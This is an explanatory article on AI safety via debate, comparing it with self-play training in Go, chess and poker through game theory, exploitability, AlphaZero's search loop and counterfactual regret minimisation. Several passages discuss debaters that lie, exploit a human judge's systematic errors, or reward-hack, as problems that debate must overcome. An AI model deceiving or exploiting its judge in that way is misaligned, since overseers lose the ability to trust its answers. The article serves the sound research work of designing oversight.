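# Self-play in Go, chess and poker as a model for training AI debaters

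## The debate game and the terms used to analyse it

In AI safety research, debate is a proposed training method in which two copies of an AI system argue over a question, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training reinforces what the winner did. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. They hoped that self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself, would produce strong debaters because it had already produced superhuman players of Go and chess.

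Debate is meant for questions that the judge could not answer alone. Most ways of teaching an AI system what people want need a person who can either demonstrate the right behaviour or recognise it. People can often recognise behaviour they can't demonstrate. For example, someone who could never make a simulated robot do a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. But some questions are too hard for a person even to recognise the right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives the example of judging whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which can take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. An AI system's answer to such a question might contain a mistake that the person checking it would never spot.

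One remedy is to train a second system to point out mistakes. But a person then has to judge whether each alleged mistake is real, which may be just as hard, and the criticism may itself be flawed. Irving and colleagues extended this approach by letting the two systems keep answering each other until they reach a point of dispute that a person can check.

### The rules

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

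1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The payoff is zero-sum: each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

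The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for which the 2018 paper suggests: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Neither debater is assigned a wrong answer to defend, and both may defend the same answer. The debaters argue as part of training. Afterwards, the system can give its answer and stop after step 2, without the argument.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of passports and sides with Alice, until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind, Bob wins.

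This debate leaves out nearly everything relevant to choosing a vacation, including the beaches and Hawaii. The verdict can still be informative because Alice wanted to win, so she would presumably have used a better objection to Bali than the passport if she had known one. But if Alice is bad at finding objections, her failure to mention other drawbacks is no evidence that Bali has no others. So the proposal needs debaters who play very well and a precise account of what playing well means.

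For debate to work, lying must also be harder than refuting a lie. This is the central claim of Irving and colleagues, who treat whether it holds in a particular setting as a question for experiments.

Researchers have since varied the rules. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one language model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model, which stays fixed throughout training, acts as the judge.

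### Zero-sum games and optimal play

A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the rewards add up to one, because Bob gets 1 − r if the judge model's votes give Alice a reward of r. Subtracting a half from each reward makes the game zero-sum without changing which strategies are better.

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that could arise. The plan can involve chance, such as bluffing with a particular hand one time in five. A best response to a strategy is one that does best against an opponent who sticks to that strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

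Optimal play starts from a more pessimistic thought. Suppose the opponent always finds the best response to whatever strategy a player picks. The sensible choice is then the strategy whose worst case is least bad, which is why this is also called minimax play. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite two-player zero-sum game the best result the first player can guarantee is exactly the result to which the second player can hold them. Writing u(s, t) for the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy s and the second uses t:

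max over s of [min over t of u(s, t)] = min over t of [max over s of u(s, t)] = v

The number v is the value of the game. In these games, a strategy is optimal exactly when it is part of a Nash equilibrium. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2023) note in *Student of Games* that the equilibria are also interchangeable, so if there are several, each player can take a strategy from a different one and the result is still an equilibrium.

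Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, explain that in a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players take turns on each side. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players. Debate was designed for two players, so the guarantee can apply to it, although speaking first or last might well be an advantage. Irving and colleagues suggest several ways to correct for this, including running each debate twice with the order reversed.

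"Optimal" here refers only to winning. Optimal play gets the best result that the scoring rules allow in Go, or that the judge allows in debate. The idea that optimal play in debate will consist of true and useful statements is a further hypothesis about judges.

### Perfect and imperfect information

In a game of perfect information, such as chess or Go, the players move one at a time and each can see everything relevant to the state of the game. Poker has imperfect information, because neither player sees the other's cards. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* why this difference matters for a program. In chess the choice is at least conceptually simple, since the program should pick the move that leads to the most valuable position. In poker the value of a bet depends on what the opponent will infer from it, and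 so on what the player would have done with all the other hands they might have held. A predictable player reveals their cards, so good play usually involves some randomness.

Debate resembles a game of perfect information because each debater can read everything the other has said, but Irving and colleagues add two qualifications. If the debaters speak simultaneously, each must choose a statement without knowing the other's. Even when they take turns, neither sees the other's thinking, which makes the game somewhat like poker when the players have limited computing power. A player with unlimited computing power could work out everything that mattered from the position alone. Irving and colleagues propose letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which are the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. Kenton and colleagues' debaters had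 no such access, and each reasoned in private before writing its public statement.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of optimal play. It is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against its best response:

exploitability of s = v − min over t of u(s, t)

Rock-paper-scissors is a good test case. It is zero-sum, and it has imperfect information because the players choose at the same time. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Neither side has an advantage, so the game's value v is 0.

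Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock (half the games), ties with paper (a quarter) and loses to scissors (a quarter), so the opponent gains an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a game. The table compares the player's average result against each fixed choice with that of someone who plays all three equally often.

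| Opponent always plays | Rock ½, paper ¼, scissors ¼ | Equal thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | −0.25 | 0 |
| Scissors | +0.25 | 0 |

An opponent who mixes the three choices gets a weighted average of these results, so no mixture does better than always playing paper. The exploitability of the rock-heavy strategy is therefore 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. The equilibrium strategy, which plays each choice a third of the time, has an exploitability of zero.

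For a pair of strategies, s₁ for the first player and s₂ for the second, researchers usually average the two shortfalls:

exploitability of (s₁, s₂) = ½ × [max over t of u₁(t, s₂) + max over t of u₂(s₁, t)]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two players' payoffs. The value of the game cancels out because it counts as v for one player and −v for the other. This is useful because finding the value of a game is in general as hard as finding optimal play. If both players use the rock-heavy strategy, the formula gives ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. If one of them switches to playing each move a third of the time, it gives 0.125.

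Suppose the rock-heavy player has only met opponents who play scissors too often. The player has beaten all of them on average, while someone playing equal thirds has only broken even. A league table would therefore rank the exploitable player first. A match between the two would not reveal the weakness, because they would break even on average. The weakness appears against an opponent who plays a lot of paper. A player's record against particular opponents therefore doesn't show whether its strategy is unbeatable, which depends on how the strategy does against every possible opponent.

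The same thing happens in less trivial games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a program for 100,000 episodes on Leduc poker, a version of poker small enough for a computer to calculate best responses exactly. The program lost 0.72 a game against a nearly optimal opponent. Its exploitability was about 2.4, slightly worse than that of a player who acts at random. The match made the program look better than it was because the nearly optimal opponent played safe and didn't try to exploit its mistakes.

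Exploitability has two drawbacks. First, it counts only the worst case, so a strong chess program with a single losing line scores the same as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues point this out and suggest also considering how much training it takes to find that line. Second, computing an exact best response requires going through the whole tree of possible play, which is infeasible for Go, with roughly 10^170 decision points. Researchers can instead freeze the program and train an opponent solely to beat it. If the opponent succeeds, its result gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If it fails, the program may have no weakness, or the search may not have been good enough.

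All of this applies to debate too, at least in theory. If neither side of a debate has an advantage, optimal play wins half the time. A debater that wins only 30% of such debates against an opponent trained specifically to beat it, before the same judge, therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.2 in units of win probability. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) propose a similar check, which is to hold Alice fixed, keep training Bob, and see whether Alice's reward drops.

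### Self-play and the question it raises

Self-play is a family of training methods in which a program plays against copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). The program typically starts by playing at random and shifts game by game towards whatever has been winning.

Whether self-play leads to optimal play depends on the game and on the method. The crudest method, which trains each new version to beat only the one before, fails in rock-paper-scissors. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats its predecessor, but the fourth is identical to the first. According to *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), this kind of self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that a version which beats the latest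 one also beats all the earlier ones. Irving and colleagues could imagine a similar cycle in debate, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to refute lies because neither tells any. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

They knew of no theory that explains why self-play should settle at optimal play. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving likewise wrote that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements, though self-play had worked well in practice for Go and other games. The case for using self-play in debate therefore depends heavily on its record in those games.

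Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give a more exact list of what a developer would have to show. Training must have brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game, not just to a point where small changes no longer help. Near that equilibrium, the system must rarely give wrong answers, which requires human judgements that are good enough and free of systematic errors a debater could exploit. Results from Go, chess and poker could support the first claim if the programs came close to optimal play rather than just beating every opponent they met. They much less clearly support the others, because no human judge decides who has won a game of Go. This raises the question of what must be true of debate for the success of self-play in games to be evidence about it.

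## How self-play produced superhuman Go and chess programs

Self-play owes most of its reputation to three programs from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The first two played only Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. No program can search through all the possibilities in Go, because a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 for chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*).

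Chess programs got around a similar problem by looking some way ahead and scoring the positions they reached. Grandmasters helped write the scoring formulas, which considered factors such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the king. The overview *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that nobody found a formula that worked well for Go, so Go programs had to learn from games how to judge a position.

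### AlphaGo

Silver and colleagues began AlphaGo's training by teaching a neural network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games played online between strong human players. This policy network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move. It predicted the human player's move 57% of the time.

The researchers then trained a copy of the network through self-play. It played 1.28 million games in one day, in 10,000 batches of 128. After each batch, the researchers adjusted it to make the moves from games it had won more likely and the moves from games it had lost less likely. For each batch, they drew its opponent at random from a pool of its earlier versions. The pool was meant to keep it from learning to beat only its latest version, as in the rock-paper-scissors cycle. By the end, the self-play network won more than 80% of its games against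 the network that imitated people.

AlphaGo also used a second network, the value network, to predict the winner from a given position. To train it, the researchers had the self-play network play some 30 million further games against itself and took one position from each. They used only one position per game because consecutive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. An earlier value network trained on whole games had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions.

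In matches, AlphaGo combined the networks with tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. The search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger one from self-play. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network focused on a single best move. So in this first program, self-play mainly contributed the ability to judge positions.

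AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a formal match, although he won two of five faster informal games. In March 2016 a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### The training loop of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), used no human games. Its single neural network takes a position and outputs a list of move probabilities, p, and a value, v, which estimates the result for the player about to move on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Before training, the network's settings are random, so both outputs are meaningless. Training then repeats the following steps.

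1. The program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations from the current position, with the network as its guide.
2. The search produces its own move probabilities, π. These are proportional to the number of times the search visited each move.
3. The program plays a move. For the first 30 moves of a game it draws the move at random according to π, which gives variety, and after that it plays the most visited move.
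4. The same program plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
5. The rules determine the winner. Each position from the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
6. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z. The improved network then guides later searches.

The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Each round of training teaches the network to choose, without search, roughly the moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better guesses and finds even better moves. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, its network was rated only 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat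 Fan Hui.

### How the search divides its attention

A simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to a running average for every move along the line. At each step the simulation follows the move a with the highest score under a rule known as PUCT:

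score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves at s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found so far for move a in position s, N(s, a) is the number of visits to that move, and P(s, a) is its prior, the probability the network gave it before the search began. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second part of the score is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits to the move accumulate.

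Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 100 visits in total, so the square root is 10.

| | Value Q | Prior P | Visits N | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.55 | 0.10 | 60 | 0.10 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.02 | ≈ 0.57 |
| Move B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.40 × 10 / 21 ≈ 0.19 | ≈ 0.69 |

Move A looks better so far, but the search tries B because the network rated B highly and there is still little evidence against it. If B's average stayed at 0.50 and the search ignored all other moves, B would get about 50 more visits before the search returned to A. If the search found a strong reply to B during those visits, B's average would fall and the search would return to A sooner.

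The same numbers show what the network learns. If the search stopped at 100 visits, π would be 0.60 for A and 0.20 for B, whereas the network's own probabilities were 0.10 and 0.40. Training would therefore push the network towards A. The quantity that training minimises is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave the position a value of 0.5 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The second term, a sum over all the moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. In the example, suppose we treat all the other moves as a single move with a prior of 0.50 and 20 visits. The second term would then fall from 1.70 to 0.95 if the network matched the search exactly. The third term, which the constant k keeps small, discourages extreme values of the network's parameters,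 θ.

Two further features keep the loop from settling too early on a few moves. During training, the program mixes random noise into the priors at the current position, at a weight of one quarter, so that the search has some chance of trying any legal move. The search also averages over many evaluations. Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that the network's errors therefore tend to cancel out. Traditional chess programs instead use alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side plays its best move at every step, so a single badly misjudged position can determine which move the program chooses.

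### From Go to chess and shogi

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, with a separate network for each game. Since chess and shogi allow draws, z could also be 0. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports the final results. The table lists them beside AlphaGo Zero's results, and its numbers of chess and shogi games come from the 2017 preprint.

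| Program | Self-play training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million games, 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | Won 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million games, 40 days | AlphaGo Master | Won 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games, 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games, 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
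| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | Won 61% of games |

AlphaGo Master, a version first trained on human games, had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs in chess and shogi. The short training times were largely due to hardware, since AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips.

Training on human games turned out to limit a program's strength. Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate expert moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later preferred some that professionals had not known. It learned ladders, a simple kind of chase across the board, only late in its training, although human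 beginners learn them early.

The precautions against cycling became weaker from one program to the next. AlphaGo trained against a pool of past versions. In AlphaGo Zero, the best version so far generated all the games, and a new version replaced it only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match. AlphaZero had neither safeguard and always played against its latest network. AlphaGo Zero's test would not have caught a cycle, because in a cycle each new version beats the last. Yet Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. They also report that AlphaZero reached similar strength each time they repeated its training.

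One plausible reason is that AlphaZero's network learns from a search that also examines replies the current opponent would rarely choose, rather than simply copying whatever beat the previous version. In rock-paper-scissors there is nothing to look ahead to, because the players choose at the same time.

### What the rules contribute

Irving and colleagues point out that one can view AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. The rules contribute a lot to training, including in some ways that are easy to overlook.

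A program that knows the rules of Go or chess can work out exactly what position any sequence of moves leads to. AlphaGo Zero relied on this constantly. At 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, its 4.9 million games involved more than a trillion simulations. Each simulation reached the correct position for its moves, even when the network misjudged how good that position was.

A computer can also score each game immediately, without a human judge. A person who took one minute to judge each of those 4.9 million games would need more than nine years without a break. Even in Go, the researchers had to choose their scoring rules with some care, because the rules people normally use do not give a well-defined score if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. For self-play they used Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position.

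Finally, the players can affect the result only by playing. Reaching a position that the opponent's value network misjudges may help a Go program win, but the program cannot make the scoring procedure miscount. A program that wins more often against every opponent is better at Go by definition, so training to win is the same as training to play well. Results scored by the rules also correct the value network. If it rates a lost position as won, games from that position will keep ending in defeat, and training will lower the estimate.

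AlphaGo Zero did not always use the final score. To save computing time, it resigned games when its estimated chance of winning was very low, so in those games its own estimate determined the result. A mistaken estimate could then have reinforced itself, because the program would have recorded a loss without playing on. To limit such errors, the researchers turned off resignation in 10% of games and checked how many of the positions it would have resigned were winnable. They set the resignation threshold to keep this share below 5%. They could make this check because a Go game can always be played to the end and scored.

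### What the victories showed

The three programs beat the strongest opponents available, human or machine. AlphaZero beat Stockfish from each of the most common human openings and when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one that used a strong library of opening moves. Wins against particular opponents do not establish that the programs played optimally, or that more training would have made them do so.

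Optimal play does exist in these games. Every position s has a true value, v*(s), which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there:

- if the game is over at s, v*(s) is the result;
- otherwise, v*(s) = max over moves a of [−v*(position after a)].

The minus sign appears because the opponent moves next and the game is zero-sum. Go is far too large for a program to compute v* in this way. Silver and colleagues say that they would ideally use v* but in practice estimate something else, which is how the game would end if their own program played both sides:

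value network's estimate ≈ result when the program plays itself ≈ v*

Training measures the error in the first approximation but not the second, because (z − v)² compares the network's prediction with the result of a self-play game. If both copies of a program overlook the same strong reply, the measured error will be small even though the prediction is wrong against an opponent who finds the reply. Random exploration makes such oversights less likely but doesn't rule them out. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a strong program of the AlphaZero type consistently loses to an attack of this general kind.

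The match scores show that the programs fell short of optimal play. They played Go under a rule that gives White 7.5 points for moving second, which makes ties impossible, so one colour must have a winning strategy. In the 2017 preprint's match against AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero lost 19 of its 50 games as White and 21 of its 50 as Black. It therefore lost at least 19 games with whichever colour has the winning strategy.

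Chess experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. If they are right, AlphaZero made a decisive mistake in each of its six losses to Stockfish. It had lost none of the 100 games in the preprint's match. The later match was longer and played under different conditions, and it revealed failures that the first had not.

All three programs used Monte Carlo tree search, some forms of which converge to optimal play as the number of simulations grows without limit. But a real program stops after a finite number, such as AlphaGo Zero's 1,600, and the convergence proof does not establish how good its moves are at that point.

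### The strongest programs in 2025 and 2026

Stockfish, which has borrowed from its rivals, is again the strongest chess program. In the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, it beat Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method, with 36 wins, 43 draws and 21 losses. In 2026 it beat a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 points to 41 for its twelfth season title in a row, as reported in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

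Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, but since 2020 a small neural network has scored the positions that the search reaches. In 2017 Silver and colleagues had written that such programs could not yet compete with those that used faster, handwritten formulas. The network for Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, was trained on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, which learned through self-play. So much of the best chess program's ability to evaluate positions today comes from self-play, although it does not use AlphaZero's search.

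Chess programs are also still improving. The announcement of Stockfish 19 (2026) reports that it gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. If each pair is two games from the same opening with the colours swapped, an optimal player could never lose a pair, because each player gets the opening's advantage once. Version 18 lost many pairs, so it was still some way from optimal play.

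The leading open-source Go program is KataGo, which volunteers train by running self-play games on their own computers. Its current training run began in November 2020 and has produced more than 106 million games, according to KataGo's website. In August 2026 the project began self-play with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. According to the site, its ratings of KataGo's networks may be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another.

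In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, won a three-game match against KataGo. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called it a first, but the conditions strongly favoured him. He received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. He still lost the first game badly, then won the next two.

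## Why poker needed a different kind of self-play

AlphaZero's method needs every position to have a value that doesn't depend on how the players reached it. Positions in poker lack this property because some cards are hidden. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives the rules of Kuhn poker, a game small enough to show why.

The deck has three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card. The first player either bets a second chip or passes. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose the chip already in the pot, or call by adding a second chip, and then the higher card wins the pot. After a pass, the second player can also pass, and then the higher card wins, or bet, and then the first player must call or fold.

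Suppose the second player holds the 2 and faces a bet. The first player has either the 1 or the 3. If the first player always bets with the 3, and bluffs with the 1 a fraction b of the time, then

average result of calling = (2b − 2) / (1 + b)

Folding always loses one chip. Calling loses two if the first player never bluffs, so folding is better. If the first player always bluffs, calling breaks even on average and is better than folding. So the best reply to the same bet with the same card depends on what the first player would have done with a card they may not be holding.

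The formula also shows why good players randomise. If a player never bluffs, the opponent should fold to a bet, so the player wins little with the 3. The opponent does better by calling if the player always bluffs. When b is exactly 1/3, calling and folding both lose one chip on average, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

### Why AlphaZero's search fails

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win or loss counts double if either player chose scissors. At equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against this mixture, every choice earns zero on average. Rock, for example, loses one point to paper 40% of the time and wins two points from scissors 20% of the time.

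Suppose the first player chooses, and the second player then chooses without seeing the first choice. A program that looked one move ahead, as in Go, would calculate what each of its three options is worth if both sides play optimally. Each is worth zero. These values are correct, but the program can't use them to find the 40–40–20 mixture. Choosing each option a third of the time would look just as good, yet an opponent who always played rock would then gain an average of a third of a point per game.

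Rock, paper and scissors are each worth zero only while the player mixes them in the right proportions. If the player always chose scissors, the opponent would switch to rock and scissors would be worth −2. In Go, the best move remains the best even if the opponent predicts it.

### Regret matching

Poker programs got around this with a different learning rule. A player's regret for an option is how much better that option would have done than the one the player chose, given what the opponent did. In regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, a player adds up these regrets and chooses each option in proportion to its total:

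R(a) = Σ over past rounds of [u(a, opponent's choice) − u(own choice, opponent's choice)]

next probability of a = max(R(a), 0) / Σ over all options of max(R, 0)

If no option has a positive total, the player chooses at random. The table follows a player through three rounds of ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Neller and Lanctot work through the first two rounds, and the third round applies the same rule to a win. Each group of three numbers is in the order rock, paper, scissors.

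| Round | Strategy | Player, opponent | Result | New regrets | Total regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Rock, paper | −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, ⅓, ⅔ | Scissors, rock | −1 | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | ⅙, ½, ⅓ | Paper, rock | +1 | −1, 0, −2 | 0, 3, 0 |

In round 1 the player plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, scoring one point more, and scissors would have won, scoring two points more. So in round 2 the player chooses scissors with probability two thirds, paper with probability one third, and doesn't choose rock.

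After round 3, only paper has a positive total, so the player will certainly choose paper in round 4. An opponent who knew this would play scissors and win every time. But the average of the first three strategies is about 17% rock, 39% paper and 44% scissors, which loses at most 0.22 a game. Even with the fourth strategy included, the average loses at most 0.42. The average also changes less and less over time, while the latest strategy swings widely from round to round.

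### Why the average approaches equilibrium

A player's average regret after T rounds is how much more the player would have won per round, on average, by using the best fixed strategy throughout. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues state a theorem that if both players of a zero-sum game have average regret below ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε, meaning that neither player could gain as much as 2ε by switching to another strategy.

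The proof takes only a few lines. Let s̄₁ and s̄₂ be the two average strategies, and let ū be the first player's average result over all the rounds. The second player's result is −ū, so low regret for both players means

max over s of u(s, s̄₂) − ū < ε

ū − min over t of u(s̄₁, t) < ε

Adding the two lines removes ū:

max over s of u(s, s̄₂) − min over t of u(s̄₁, t) < 2ε

The exploitability of the pair of average strategies is half of the left-hand side, so it is below ε. The term ū cancels only because one player's gain is the other's loss. With three or more players it does not cancel, and the argument fails. The proof also implies nothing about the latest strategies, which may oscillate forever.

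Regret matching makes regret small. When both players use it in rock-paper-scissors, their average strategies approach playing each move a third of the time.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Each poker hand involves many decisions, and a complete plan for all of them is far too large to treat as a single option. Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which instead applies regret matching separately to each decision, represented by an information set. An information set groups all situations that look the same to the player who must act, such as "I hold the 2 and my opponent has bet". Kuhn poker has 12 information sets.

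1. Both players start by choosing at random everywhere.
2. The program goes through the game and works out, for each information set, the average result of each action if both players otherwise keep to their current strategies.
3. It computes the regret for each action and adds it to that action's total.
4. Regret matching turns the totals into a new strategy for every information set.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and returns the average strategy.

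The regret for action a at information set I, for player i, is

r(I, a) = π₋ᵢ(I) × [value of choosing a at I − value of the current strategy at I]

The weight π₋ᵢ(I) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to I if player i always played to reach it. The name "counterfactual" comes from this supposition. Without it, a player who had stopped entering a situation would never learn that it had become profitable.

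In Kuhn poker, the second player starts by calling and folding equally often when holding the 2 and facing a bet. Against an opponent who bets at random, calling is worth 0, folding −1 and the mixture −0.5, so the regret for calling is 0.5. This regret is weighted by 1/6, because the player gets the 2 a third of the time and then faces a bet half the time. Calling is the only action with positive regret, so the player always calls in the second round.

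Meanwhile, the first player has learned that a random opponent often folds, so in the second round it always bluffs when it holds the 1. The opponent now calls every bluff, so each one loses two chips, whereas passing and then folding would lose one. The first player's bluffing frequency, which rose from 50% in the first round to 100% in the second, falls to 37.5% in the third and will change again in further rounds.

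Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. It follows that

average regret ≤ Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T

where Δ is the gap between the best and worst payoffs, |I| the player's number of information sets and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them. The program needs four times as many rounds to halve this bound.

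CFR is still self-play, since the program improves against its own changing strategy. But AlphaZero's network learns mainly from the moves its search favoured, while CFR also tracks the actions it did not take. CFR's guarantee also applies to the average of its strategies over training, not to the last one.

### From Cepheus to Pluribus

Cepheus plays heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10^14 decision points. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) extends the 2015 article that announced Cepheus. Its strategy came from 1,579 rounds of CFR+, a variant of CFR, which took 68.5 days and 900 years of processor time. CFR+ never lets an action's total regret fall below zero, so an action that did badly for a long time can return as soon as it proves useful. The resulting strategy was so close to optimal that someone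 who played perfectly against it for 12 hours a day over 70 years could not be confident of having found a flaw.

Cepheus uses its latest strategy instead of its average strategy. In CFR+, the latest strategies also tended towards equilibrium, and when Bowling and colleagues computed the average, it was more exploitable than the latest strategy. The theorem guarantees that averaging works, but it doesn't rule out other ways of reaching equilibrium.

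In no-limit hold'em, players choose the size of their bets, which raises the number of decision points above 10^160. Earlier programs had solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands and bets together, and professionals beat them. DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) instead works out its strategy afresh at every decision. Between decisions, it tracks only the probability that it would have reached this point with each possible hand and how much the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs. It then runs CFR on the next few actions and uses a neural network to estimate what happens after that.

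Moravčík and colleagues prove that this procedure's exploitability is less than k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the network's largest error, T is the number of CFR rounds, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes so that it can play at human speed, and with this shortcut the proof no longer applies.

Libratus, also from 2017, starts from a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* reports that Libratus computed the blueprint with a version of CFR that samples parts of the game, then solved smaller portions in more detail during play. Pluribus (2019) has a similar design for six players. When its search stops before the end of a hand, it lets each player choose among several blueprint strategies for the rest.

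The table gives results against people, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes. The ± values are one standard deviation. Professionals often aim to win 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand against weaker opponents.

| Program | Game | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | Two-player limit | Top fifth of regular visitors to its website | +87 |
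| DeepStack | Two-player no-limit | Professionals, 44,000 hands | Statistically significant win |
| Libratus | Two-player no-limit | Four top professionals | +147 ± 39 |
| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit | Elite professionals | Win |
| ReBeL | Two-player no-limit | Dong Kim, a top professional, 7,500 hands | +165 ± 69 |
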